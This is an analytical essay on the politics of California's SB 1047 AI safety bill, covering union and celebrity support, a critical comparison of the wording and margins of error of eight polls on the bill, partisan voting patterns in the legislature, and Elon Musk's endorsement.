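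Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California, raised a concern closer to those of the AI safety movement. It warned of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late to impose safeguards. Both women's groups compared AI to social media, arguing that lawmakers had waited until social media was everywhere before trying to regulate it, and had then found the damage hard to reverse. This is a reason to pass some law early, but it doesn't show that SB 1047 was the right one.

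| Who wrote to Newsom | Date in September 2024 | Harm closest to the writers | Wider danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | 9 | Fake pornography and stolen likenesses | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| NOW | By 11 | Greater harm to women and other vulnerable groups | Dangers described by AI experts |
| Fund Her | By 11 | The same failure to regulate early as with social media | A race to build independently thinking AI |
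| NAVA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy | 19 | Imitated voices and political deepfakes | No particular catastrophe |
| Individual artists | 24 | None, since Newsom had signed the replica bills | "Grave threats" to everyone |

### The other unions

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly 2 million members, supported SB 1047 before SAG-AFTRA did. The bill's sponsors also listed the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions among its supporters, but did not give the unions' reasons.

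The whistleblower protections were the part of the bill closest to ordinary union business, but they would have covered employees of AI developers, few of whom belong to the unions that represent grocery clerks or ironworkers. These unions more likely backed the bill because they expected AI to affect their own members eventually and wanted the state to start regulating the companies. Screen Daily's report on the signing of the replica bills included a warning that AI threatened "workers in all fields", which would have concerned any union.

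The list doesn't show how many workers wanted the bill. A union's leaders can endorse a bill without asking the members, and a federation represents many unions, so the same worker may belong to two organizations on the list. The performers' support was more visible because individuals backed the bill publicly under their own names.

### Who recruited the performers?

According to Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, Encode recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members. The campaign openly sought well-known supporters. On a web page titled *Help spread the word!*, it asked "creators and influencers" to post short videos and tell other influencers to do the same. The sponsors offered them talking points, a draft script and feedback on their recordings.

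At least 11 members of the union had posted in support of the bill before the artists' letter came out. Some may have used the sponsors' material, but the comedian Adam Conover probably did not. In his video, he said that much of the talk of a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks.

A person in contact with the celebrities told Lovely that one of the signers wrote the artists' letter. If so, the signers did more than sign a text written by the sponsors. But the source was anonymous and, like Lovely, evidently sympathetic to the campaign.

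Some of the best-known performers needed little persuading. Alexander described the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt as a long-time effective altruist. Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI board members who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The director Adam McKay had made *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who ignore an approaching disaster, and AI safety advocates had praised it as a metaphor for their own situation. Gordon-Levitt's connections fit the complaint that a small network of effective altruists was behind the bill, but no similar connections are known for most of the other signers.

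### Ball's criticism

After the veto, Ball wrote that the performers Encode recruited "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI". He claimed that some supported the bill even though they dismissed the possibility of such a risk. He thought they disliked technology in general and AI in particular, and would support anything that hurt it.

Conover's video comes closest to Ball's description, although even Conover thought the companies were creating real risks. He doubted that machines would rebel, but SB 1047 also covered people using AI to cause a disaster. Some reporters made the bill's purpose less clear. Crimmins's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* wrongly said in a subheading that SB 1047 "would further limit deepfakes". Fans who heard about the bill only from actors could easily have made the same mistake.

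Other signers do not fit Ball's account. Jason Winston George, an actor who had helped negotiate the end of the strike, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" but also said, "I’m not afraid of AI." The artists' letter praised AI's "dazzling potential". Sean Astin also wrote separately to Newsom, arguing that SB 1047 was the only bill dealing with the largest language models and the computer clusters that technology giants used. Most news summaries left out the bill's rules on clusters, so Astin, or someone advising him, had looked at it fairly closely.

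Lovely's anonymous contact claimed that many of the celebrities had read the whole bill and had opinions about particular sections. This claim is hard to check, and it would be surprising if it were true of most of the 125 signers. Ball was probably right that the typical signer knew little about catastrophic risk. His explanation that they supported the bill out of hostility to AI is less convincing, because people can want safeguards on a technology they like or use.

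Supporters could also reply that coalition members have to agree on a bill but not on why they want it. SB 1047 would have imposed the same duties on developers whether a signer feared engineered viruses or resented Silicon Valley. Time's *Governor Newsom’s Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* cited support from both the state's labor federation and Elon Musk as evidence of the bill's wide appeal. Opponents did not all have the same reasons either.

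This reply works well for September 2024, when the text was final and Newsom could only sign or veto it, but less well while legislators are still writing a bill. At that stage, someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe might give up a rule that burdens developers without making anyone safer, while someone who simply dislikes AI might fight to keep it. Ball was mainly worried about future bills of this kind. He urged safety advocates to avoid a broad alliance against AI and instead propose smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency. SB 53 later combined whistleblower and transparency rules.

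The signers' reasons also affect how much their support should count as evidence. An endorsement from people who know little about a danger is almost no evidence of how serious it is. A governor can still learn from it that the issue matters to people whose support he values, and this was the main thing the performers could offer.

### After the replica bills and the veto

Before the veto, some of the celebrities suspected that Newsom had "played them", according to Lovely's contact. They thought he had signed the replica bills with great publicity so that people would believe he had dealt with AI, while planning to veto SB 1047, which they called the "big one". Others trusted him to sign it.

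Signing the replica bills made it politically easier for Newsom to veto SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA had already won the laws that mattered most to its members' work, so it had less reason to break with him over SB 1047. The timing does not prove that he meant to mislead anyone. The replica bills were the union's own priority and easy to sign, since AB 2602 had passed the Senate 37–1. SB 1047 had powerful opponents, and he still had time to decide.

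NOW had received nothing comparable and reacted angrily. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, Nunes accused Newsom of siding with "unregulated Big Tech" and failing his constituents. She wrote that unregulated AI would "continue to have devastating consequences", which suggests she had existing harms in mind as much as future disasters.

In 2025 SAG-AFTRA kept working on laws about performers' rights. It backed AB 412, a bill to make developers disclose the copyrighted material they use to train generative AI, according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*. In October it praised Newsom for signing SB 683, another law protecting people's likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*. Astin was by then the union's president. SAG-AFTRA may still have been concerned about catastrophic risk, since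 in 2024 it had supported the replica bills and SB 1047 in the same month.

Artists and AI safety advocates had a more direct shared interest in May 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' groups, wrote to Senate leaders that wiping out dozens of these laws would undermine public safety and creators' rights (The Trichordist, *@human_artistry Campaign Letter Opposing AI Safe Harbor Moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Encode was also fighting the moratorium, which threatened California's protections against deepfakes and any state law on catastrophic risk.

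## What did California voters think, and why did the polls disagree?

At least eight polls in 2024 asked people about SB 1047 or a very similar proposal. In seven, between 59 and 78 percent were in favor. In the other, which CalChamber publicized just before the legislature's final votes, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The pollsters described the bill in very different ways, and most respondents probably knew little about it beforehand.

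None of the organizations behind the polls was neutral. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a California poll in May, according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) summarizes the results. In September, YouGov polled registered voters nationwide about the bill for Economic Security Project Action, which called itself a co-sponsor. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) lists the questions and answers.

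The Latino Community Foundation (2024) polled Latino voters in California on many subjects, including housing costs and the presidential race. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 75 percent of those polled supported the bill. The foundation had itself taken a side, since the bill's sponsors listed it as part of their coalition in a statement reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

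AIPI, which favors regulation, ran three polls of its own and a fourth with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. It announced the July results in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, where it said it existed to "both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI's *Poll* covers early August, and its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* covers the joint poll with Ball. The firm Bold Decision conducted the poll that CalChamber publicized. Rosenblatt (2024), a partner at the firm, published five of the questions in full in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

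| Pollster | Organization behind it | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Margin of error | Support–oppose (%) | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 77–not given | At least +54 |
| AIPI | AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 | 59–20 | +39 |
| AIPI | AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | 65–25 | +40 |
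| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | CalChamber | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.09 | 28–46 | −18 |
| AIPI, according to The American Prospect | AIPI | Late August | Californians | Not given | 70–not given | At least +40 |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered US voters | ±3.1 | 78–12 | +66 |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | AIPI | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 62–25 | +37 |
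| BSP Research | Latino Community Foundation | By September 18 | 902 Latino voters in California | ±3.3 | 75–not given | At least +50 |

Net support is the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. Where the percentage against is missing, the table gives the lowest possible net support, which assumes that everyone who did not support the bill opposed it.

### Could chance explain the difference?

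AIPI finished its early-August poll on August 5, and Bold Decision began interviewing on August 9. The bill's text did not change in between, yet Bold Decision found net support 58 points lower than AIPI had found in early August and 57 points lower than it had found in July.

Polls differ partly by chance, because each pollster talks to different people. The margin of error measures how large this effect could be. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, when opinion is evenly divided, the margin for a random sample is about 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of people polled. For 1,005 people, that is 3.09 points, the margin Rosenblatt reported. The same formula gives the margins for the Binder and Latino Community Foundation polls.

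AIPI interviewed almost as many people in July but reported a margin of error of 5.2 points, most likely because of weighting. Pollsters rarely get a sample that matches the population, so they count some people's answers more heavily than others'. If a sample has half as many people without a college degree as it should, for example, the pollster can count each of them twice. This corrects the balance, but the result then depends more on those few people, so chance differences in who was picked have a larger effect.

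YouGov published the formula it used to adjust its margin of error for weighting. The formula multiplies the basic margin by the square root of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. YouGov's weights had a CV of 0.37, which raised its margin from 2.9 points to 3.1. AIPI did not publish its formula, but if it used a similar one, its July weights had a CV of about 1.35, and its 1,000 respondents gave about as much information as a random sample of 355.

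Bold Decision's smaller margin of error does not make its poll more accurate. Rosenblatt's memo does not mention weighting. If the firm weighted its sample, the real margin of error was larger than 3.09 points, and if it didn't, the sample may have been unbalanced.

Both margins of error are also somewhat unreliable, because the formula assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of being sampled. AIPI used web panels, whose members have usually signed up to answer surveys. Most Californians don't belong to such a panel and could not have taken part. Rosenblatt wrote only that Bold Decision interviewed people online, which probably also means a panel. YouGov warned that its own margin doesn't account for bias in who joins a panel or answers a particular survey.

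Other pollsters in California account for this in their wording. Emerson College Polling's *Governor Race 2026*, which drew partly on an online panel of this kind, refers to "credibility intervals" for its subgroups. The Berkeley IGS Poll (2026) reports only that its sampling error is likely to be about 2 points.

None of this comes close to explaining the 58-point difference between the two net figures. Even with AIPI's larger margins of error, chance would rarely change that difference by more than about 10 points. Unbalanced samples are unlikely to explain it either. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) lists AIPI's weights as including education, gender, race, the 2020 vote and "survey engagement", but not age. However, age made little difference in the July poll, according to a breakdown the institute also put online. The bill was supported by 60 percent of people under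 45, 56 percent of those between 45 and 64, and 59 percent of those 65 or older. Men and women were three points apart, so a sample with far too many older men would still have produced nearly the same total.

### How the pollsters described the bill

The table compares four of the questions. YouGov's description of the bill in September was almost identical to Binder's in May, except that YouGov said the California legislature had passed it and that it could have national effects.

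| Part of the question | Binder, May | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "The proposal" | Senate Bill 1047 | SB 1047 | SB 1047, with its full title |
| Who must comply | Developers of the "most powerful AI systems" | Developers of "advanced AI" | "Small startup companies" | "Developers of large AI models" |
| What they must do | Test for safety and add reasonable safeguards | Test for safety and take precautions | Implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance |
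| Penalty | The attorney general could hold them accountable | Liability for catastrophic harm | Fines of tens of millions of dollars | Civil lawsuits by the attorney general |
| New state body | None | None | An agency | A board |
| Danger | Attacks on finance or the power grid, biological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| Argument against | None | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving, with their investment and jobs | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI |

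None of the four poll questions mentioned the $100 million threshold, which was supporters' best-known response to concerns about start-ups. Leaving it out probably reduced support for the bill somewhat in every poll.

Bold Decision began influencing its respondents before it asked them about SB 1047. It told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eighty percent said it was very or somewhat important, and people who have just said so are less likely to favor a law that might drive companies away. The memo does not name the experts behind the investment and job estimates, and 11 million jobs would be more than one for every four Californians.

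The next question described the bill, starting with a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". That agency, the Frontier Model Division, was in the bill on all four days of interviewing, although Wiener later complained that the question described a "made-up bill". The word "determine" did exaggerate the division's power, because developers would have written their own safety protocols. Amendments on August 15 removed the division, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, so it was no longer in the bill when CalChamber publicized the result in late August.

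Bold Decision described the fines less accurately. Its amounts were about right, since under the July version of the bill, penalties for a model that cost $100 million to train could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But no small start-up could have trained such a model, and a developer would not have owed the money just for ignoring a bureaucrat, because the attorney general would have had to sue.

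Bold Decision then told respondents that "some say" the bill could make companies leave, but gave no arguments for the bill. The question also left out that the bill was about safety. Finally, the firm asked for an opinion "given everything you just read", which was unreasonable after a one-sided description.

Rosenblatt's summary claims more than his poll results show. He wrote that likely voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 could hold back innovation and hurt jobs. But none of the five questions in the memo asked whether voters had this concern, which Bold Decision itself had suggested to them.

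The Frontier Model Division probably didn't turn people against the bill. When AIPI asked about it separately in July, 53 percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it. In early August, 56 percent wanted to keep it and 16 percent wanted to remove it. But AIPI had described the division as a body that would check whether developers met safety requirements, which sounds much better than an agency that gives orders to start-ups.

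### Was it a push poll?

The American Prospect reported that Wiener called Bold Decision's question the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. In a push poll in the strict sense, a campaign contacts thousands of people and pretends to ask their opinion in order to spread an accusation. People also use the term more loosely for any poll with a question that pushes respondents toward one answer.

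Bold Decision's poll was not a push poll in the strict sense. The firm interviewed about a thousand people, too few to change public opinion in a state the size of California, and it recorded and published their answers. The charge is fair in the looser sense of a poll with a slanted question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased".

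CalChamber spokeswoman Denise Davis disagreed, replying that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighting the text on financial penalties. This is a good defense of what the question said about the size of the fines and the state agency, but it doesn't address the claim about small start-ups or the missing arguments in favor of the bill.

CalChamber could also have been more open about its evidence. It got the poll into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full results on its website later that day. A reader who saw only the 46 percent figure could not have known how Bold Decision had described the bill.

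Campaigns often ask one-sided questions in private to learn which of their arguments work. The poll is informative as a test of the opponents' message. More respondents opposed the bill than supported it after reading only that message, but those opposed were still not a majority. Both the strategist and Teri Olle, of Economic Security California Action, pointed this out.

### Did 77 percent of voters support SB 1047?

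The sponsors' preferred figure, 77 percent support, has a similar problem. In the text that David Binder Research published, "the proposal" would make companies test their most powerful AI systems and add reasonable safeguards if a system could cause a catastrophe. This was close to the bill's main duty, so the poll was relevant, but it measured support for a general testing requirement. The description left out the shutdown requirement and the Frontier Model Division, both of which were in the bill in May, and gave no arguments against the proposal.

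David Binder Research then gave people more information about the core provisions, and support rose to 82 percent. The summary does not quote that information. If it was as favorable as the first description, the increase is unsurprising.

Economic Security Project Action later overstated the result when it described the poll as showing "77% of California voters favoring the bill". Its own national poll, which YouGov conducted four months after the California poll, did refer to an actual bill but again described it only favorably. The results were almost the same, at 77 percent in California and 78 percent nationally, and the most obvious thing the two polls had in common was their wording.

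Wording also changed how strongly people seemed to feel. Fifty-five percent of Binder's respondents and 54 percent of YouGov's said they strongly supported the measure, compared with 11 percent of Bold Decision's. A high share of strong answers is therefore not evidence that people had firm views before the interview.

### AIPI's polls

AIPI's July question was much more balanced. It gave both sides' arguments, including the opponents' claims that supporters were "fear mongering" and that the law would drive companies away. But its description of the bill was more favorable, mentioning tests and liability for developers who failed to take precautions but not the new division or the penalties for violations that had not yet hurt anyone. The strategist who criticized Bold Decision thought AIPI's latest question, in late August, was "much fairer".

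When AIPI announced the July results, it said 73 percent of voters supported making companies test large models for catastrophic abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the results, 67 percent supported testing, while 73 percent supported an emergency shutdown requirement. AIPI seems to have copied the wrong line. The error does not change the overall finding that both requirements were popular.

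Support in AIPI's own polls rose from 59 percent in July to 65 percent in early August and 70 percent late that month. The first increase is small enough to be chance. If the late-August poll had a margin of error similar to the others, the full 11-point rise probably wasn't chance, but it might reflect changes in the questions or the panel. Two weeks later, AIPI and Ball found 62 percent support using a different question.

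The early-August poll is less convincing where AIPI used it to argue against particular amendments. Anthropic wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe, and AIPI reported that 17 percent of voters agreed while 69 percent wanted the law to enforce safety standards beforehand. Fifty-one percent said companies should not be allowed to black out parts of their published safety protocols. Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the existing version of the bill.

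In July, about a third of AIPI's respondents had no opinion on whether the Frontier Model Division should exist, so few are likely to have thought about redactions. Their answers show a general preference for strict rules, but they aren't a mandate on redactions and don't help much in deciding whether companies should have to publish details that might be useful to hackers.

### The poll that both sides wrote

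AIPI then worked with Ball on questions that both sides could accept. Astral Codex Ten called this an adversarial collaboration, a test that people who disagree design together. Each side approves the questions before seeing the answers, so neither can easily dismiss an unwelcome result by blaming the questions.

Their description mentioned audits, certificates of compliance, lawsuits and a new state board. It gave the opponents' case first, mainly the risk that the bill would harm open-source AI and leave power with a few companies, and then the supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. This order may have helped the bill slightly, because people may remember the last arguments better. The description of the board probably hurt the bill. Respondents read that the board would "regulate these AI models", but IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety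 bill* describes a board that would focus on auditing standards.

Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, for net support of +37, two points below AIPI's July figure. If AIPI had badly slanted its July question, Ball's version should have produced a clearly different answer. This result is the best evidence that Californians favored the bill when they heard a fair summary of it. The poll still had limits because AIPI again used web panels and interviewed people only in English, whereas David Binder Research and the Latino Community Foundation also offered interviews in Spanish.

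### How firm was the support?

In AIPI's July poll, 59 percent of respondents supported SB 1047, but only 47 percent wanted their own legislators to vote for it. At least a fifth of the bill's supporters therefore did not say they wanted a yes vote. Most of the shift between the two questions was toward uncertainty rather than opposition, with 15 percent wanting a no vote and 38 percent unsure.

In AIPI's July poll, 52 percent of respondents said Newsom should sign the bill, 14 percent said he should veto it and 34 percent were unsure. YouGov later reported that 80 percent of its respondents wanted him to sign and 20 percent wanted him to reject it, but it did not offer "not sure" as an answer. Excluding the unsure respondents from AIPI's poll gives 79 percent for signing and 21 percent for a veto, nearly the same as YouGov's result.

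AIPI left out the same option when it asked whether the bill was too aggressive. Sixty percent said it was "just right", although more than a third of the same people had no opinion on how their legislators should vote. Many of them had probably only just learned what was in the bill. None of the published questions from the AIPI July, Bold Decision and YouGov polls asked whether people had already heard of SB 1047.

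The joint poll is more informative, because AIPI and Ball kept adding arguments and then asked respondents which side they agreed with.

| What respondents considered | With supporters or in favor | With opponents or against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the bill and short arguments | 62% | 25% | +37 |
| More arguments from both sides | 54% | 28% | +26 |
| The names of supporters and opponents, with further arguments | 48% | 33% | +15 |

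The +26 and +15 measure which side's arguments voters found more persuasive, and someone can find the opponents more persuasive and still want the bill to pass. But asking about arguments does not always produce a lower figure than asking about the bill. In AIPI's July poll, the supporters' arguments had a net lead of 41 points, slightly more than the bill itself, and in early August they led by 54. AIPI had summed up the opponents' case mainly as a complaint about innovation and fearmongering. With Ball's help, it added the arguments that the law should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a job for the federal government. These arguments were better and probably account for some of the drop.

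The effect of the famous names is harder to judge, because AIPI and Ball also repeated the two sides' arguments in the question that listed them. The fall from +26 to +15 may therefore not be due to the names alone. The listed supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and the state branch of the service workers' union SEIU, and the opponents included Pelosi and London Breed. In AIPI's account of the question, the opponents also included "many AI startups and investors", but not Google, Meta or OpenAI. Naming those companies might have helped the bill, since two-thirds of voters in the May poll did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety.

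Supporters were still ahead by 15 points after all this, so opponents could not fairly claim that voters were against SB 1047, nor could the sponsors fairly claim that three-quarters of the state backed it. Most Californians liked the idea of safety rules for powerful AI, and perhaps half still sided with the bill's supporters after hearing a serious case against it.

Politicians faced less risk from these voters than one would expect from the headline numbers. Nearly half of AIPI's July respondents said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, while 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator. The 38 percent is probably too high, because people who have just answered a dozen questions about AI are thinking about it more than they will be on election day. The Latino Community Foundation found that Latino voters' main concerns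 were the cost of living, housing and jobs.

### State or federal rules, and the polls since the veto

The polls also asked different questions about who should regulate AI. Bold Decision asked which level of government was best for policies on safe AI, and 51 percent chose the federal government while 25 percent chose the state. The joint poll by AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress did not act, and 47 percent wanted California to take the lead while 34 percent wanted only federal rules. These answers are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law if Congress doesn't pass one. Just before asking its question, Bold Decision had also told respondents that a state law would drive companies away.

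The issue returned in May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) surveyed 1,022 voters nationwide and found that 59 percent opposed putting the ban into the budget bill. Given the option of "both," 73 percent wanted the states and the federal government to regulate AI. This suggests that many who chose the federal government in Bold Decision's poll would have accepted state rules too.

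Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and families, was campaigning against the ban, and some of its other questions were as one-sided as the sponsors'. For instance, 81 percent agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", a statement few people seem likely to reject. The 59 percent figure is more useful, and it is close to the support for SB 1047 in AIPI's July poll and the joint poll.

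The Carnegie Endowment surveyed Californians about AI in 2025 and published the results in October, soon after Newsom signed SB 53. It found anxiety and uncertainty about how AI would affect work, privacy, safety and democracy. Carnegie was not campaigning for a bill, so its survey is a useful check on the advocates' polls. Widespread uncertainty is more consistent with the large number of undecided answers in July 2024 than with a clear public mandate.

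*California AI Compass*, an undated study, also warns against treating the public as one group. It sorts Californians into five types, including "Market Optimists" (14 percent) and "Hopeful Regulators" (23 percent). Many participants wanted legislators to regulate AI but suspected that the industry had already captured them.

A later poll dealt directly with catastrophic risk. In May 2026, Public Policy Polling surveyed voters in the Southern California district of Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that opposed his plans for AI. The group's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that a majority opposed his efforts to weaken protections from catastrophic AI risks. The district is more conservative than California as a whole, so this is a harder test of support for those protections than another statewide poll would have been. But "weaken" is an opponent's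 description of his efforts, and it could have biased the result if Public Policy Polling used it in the question.

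## Did support and opposition follow party or ideological lines?

Many people think SB 1047 did not divide people along the usual political lines. Its supporters included Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, and writers at socialist magazines. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, as did free-market think tanks and venture capitalists.

The best-known people in the debate mostly did not divide along party lines, but the legislature did. Most Democrats there voted for the bill, and most of the Republicans who voted opposed it. The joint poll by AIPI and Dean Ball found strong support among voters in both parties.

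### How legislators voted

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists votes by name but not by party. Matching the names to parties shows that 46 of the 53 Democrats who voted on SB 1047 on August 28 voted for it (87 percent), compared with 2 of the 11 Republicans (18 percent). Another 9 Democrats and 6 Republicans did not vote, although two of those Democrats had not answered the roll call that morning.

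Three other votes from the same day help to show how partisan this was.

| Bill | Democrats, for–against | Republicans, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 46–7 | 2–9 |
| SB 1337, on elections | 55–0 | 0–17 |
| AB 2655, on election deepfakes on large online platforms | 59–0 | 0–8 |
| AB 2355, on labels for political advertisements made with AI | 59–0 | 16–0 |

Legislators split along party lines on SB 1047, but less strictly than on SB 1337 and AB 2655, where nobody crossed party lines. The vote on AB 2355 shows that Republicans did not oppose every AI bill.

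Wiener's office called the Assembly vote "bipartisan" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. It was bipartisan only because two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill, and both left the Assembly that year. The four legislators listed as authors or co-authors were all Democrats, according to LegiScan.

The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Some of them also broke with their party on other bills. Bains was the only Democrat to vote against a bill on tenants that day, and Petrie-Norris the only one to vote against a bill on housing aid. Valencia withdrew his support from two bills that other Democrats passed. But Low, McCarty and Rivas voted with their party on all of these bills, so a general lean to the right does not explain their votes on SB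 1047.

Low and Rivas were also running for the seats in Congress that Anna Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas were giving up, and both Eshoo and Cárdenas had signed the letter asking Newsom for a veto. This may be a coincidence, but candidates for Congress have more reason than most state legislators to care what members of Congress think.

Local industry does not explain much about the votes. Low represented part of Silicon Valley, but so did Marc Berman, who voted for the bill and whose district included Palo Alto and Mountain View, the home of Google. Both Assembly members from San Francisco, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, also voted for it, although Pelosi and the city's mayor opposed it.

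### Republican opposition became visible late

Opposition was hard to see in the early committee votes because Republicans mostly did not vote. Open States shows a 5–0 vote in the Senate committee on May 16, with five Democrats voting yes and two Republicans not voting. The Assembly's privacy committee voted 8–0 on June 18, with all eight Democrats voting yes and all three Republicans absent.

The three absent Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, voted no when the full Assembly considered the bill in August. They may have disliked it all along or made up their minds over the summer. Irwin did change her recorded position, from yes in June to no in August, even though amendments had made the bill milder by then.

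The Senate vote changed similarly, from 32–1 in May, with seven members absent (LegiScan's *Votes*, 2024), to 30–9 in August (FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Neither total is broken down by party, but the number of senators who did not vote for the bill in May (eight) and the number who voted against it in August (nine) each matched the number of Republicans in the Senate at the time. The Republicans had gained their ninth seat by late August, when a Democrat changed parties.

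This arithmetic is consistent with a party-line vote but does not prove one. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener's office also called the August vote "bipartisan", which would mean at least one Republican senator voted for the bill. Either way, open opposition was much greater in August than in May, and the main difference was that opponents had spent the summer campaigning.

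### The camps outside the legislature

Outside the legislature, party affiliation was a poor predictor of positions on the bill. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had announced in July that they supported Trump, and they opposed the bill. So did the investors Ron Conway and Reid Hoffman, two prominent Democratic donors whom Astral Codex Ten lists among its most influential opponents. The think tanks that opposed the bill were mostly free-market groups, but the members of Congress who publicly opposed it were Democrats.

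The bill's supporters were just as mixed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was surprised by how fairly the socialist press treated the bill. He quoted a *Jacobin* article that set trillion-dollar companies seeking profit against civil society groups with other values and called the contest "capitalism versus humanity". Alexander acknowledged that the article's author, Garrison Lovely, is also an effective altruist, so the article is weak evidence that socialists in general had changed their minds, although the magazine did choose to publish it.

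Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, is a better example. His magazine called AI safety legislation "a no-brainer". Robinson wrote that he had once dismissed most predictions about AI as hype, partly because they came from people who had also exaggerated the promise of cryptocurrency. He changed his mind after using the technology, for instance by having ChatGPT play his opponent in debate practice. He now worried about autonomous weapons, engineered viruses and cyberattacks, and objected that the public had no control over the companies creating these risks.

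Robinson combines a socialist's complaint about corporate power with concern about the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

Lists of who was on which side are not always reliable. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists OpenAI as a supporter of SB 1047, but OpenAI wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill. The mistake is understandable, since Sam Altman had often called for regulation and some OpenAI employees backed the bill, but it hides one of the main facts about the companies' positions. The paper also says the bill passed on September 3, which is the date of the printed final text, when the last vote was on August 29.

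Chun and colleagues suggest that differences between countries' AI rules partly reflect how far people trust a central authority or a free market. This resembles the usual left-right divide. It fits the positions of the unions and free-market think tanks on SB 1047, but it would wrongly predict that Musk opposed the bill and Pelosi supported it.

### Musk's endorsement

Alexander was more excited about Musk's support than about anyone else's. Opponents in Silicon Valley had portrayed the bill as an attempt by overbearing Democrats to stop progress, and Musk was hard to portray as an overbearing Democrat. He posted his support on X on August 26, five days after OpenAI announced its opposition and two days before the Assembly voted.

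Musk wrote in the post that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. He had done so publicly since at least 2017, when he told a meeting of American governors that they should regulate AI before it was too late. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, and he launched it publicly that July, within the six months the letter proposed.

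Musk also knew one of the bill's main advocates, Dan Hendrycks, who was xAI's safety adviser and whose organization co-sponsored SB 1047. Alexander, a sympathetic writer, guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Hendrycks may have brought the bill to Musk's attention or explained it to him, but he did not need to persuade Musk that AI was dangerous, since Musk had been saying so for years.

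Musk had no political reason to do Wiener a favor. Wiener wrote a 2022 law protecting families who come to California for medical care for transgender children, and Musk is a fierce critic of such care. In July 2024 Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, blaming a new California law that stops schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. Six weeks later he endorsed SB 1047. His support is more credible than an ally's would have been because Wiener was one of the legislators whose politics he most disliked.

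Musk's business interests are harder to weigh, but it is difficult to see much advantage for him in SB 1047. xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024 and was building a huge computing cluster, so it was likely to train covered models and would have had to comply with the bill. Moving to Texas would not have exempted it, at least on Wiener's reading, because xAI did business in California. Musk may have had a reason to want rules that slowed OpenAI down, since he was suing it and xAI was trying to catch up with it, but the bill would have put the same duties on both companies and would not have stopped either from training new models.

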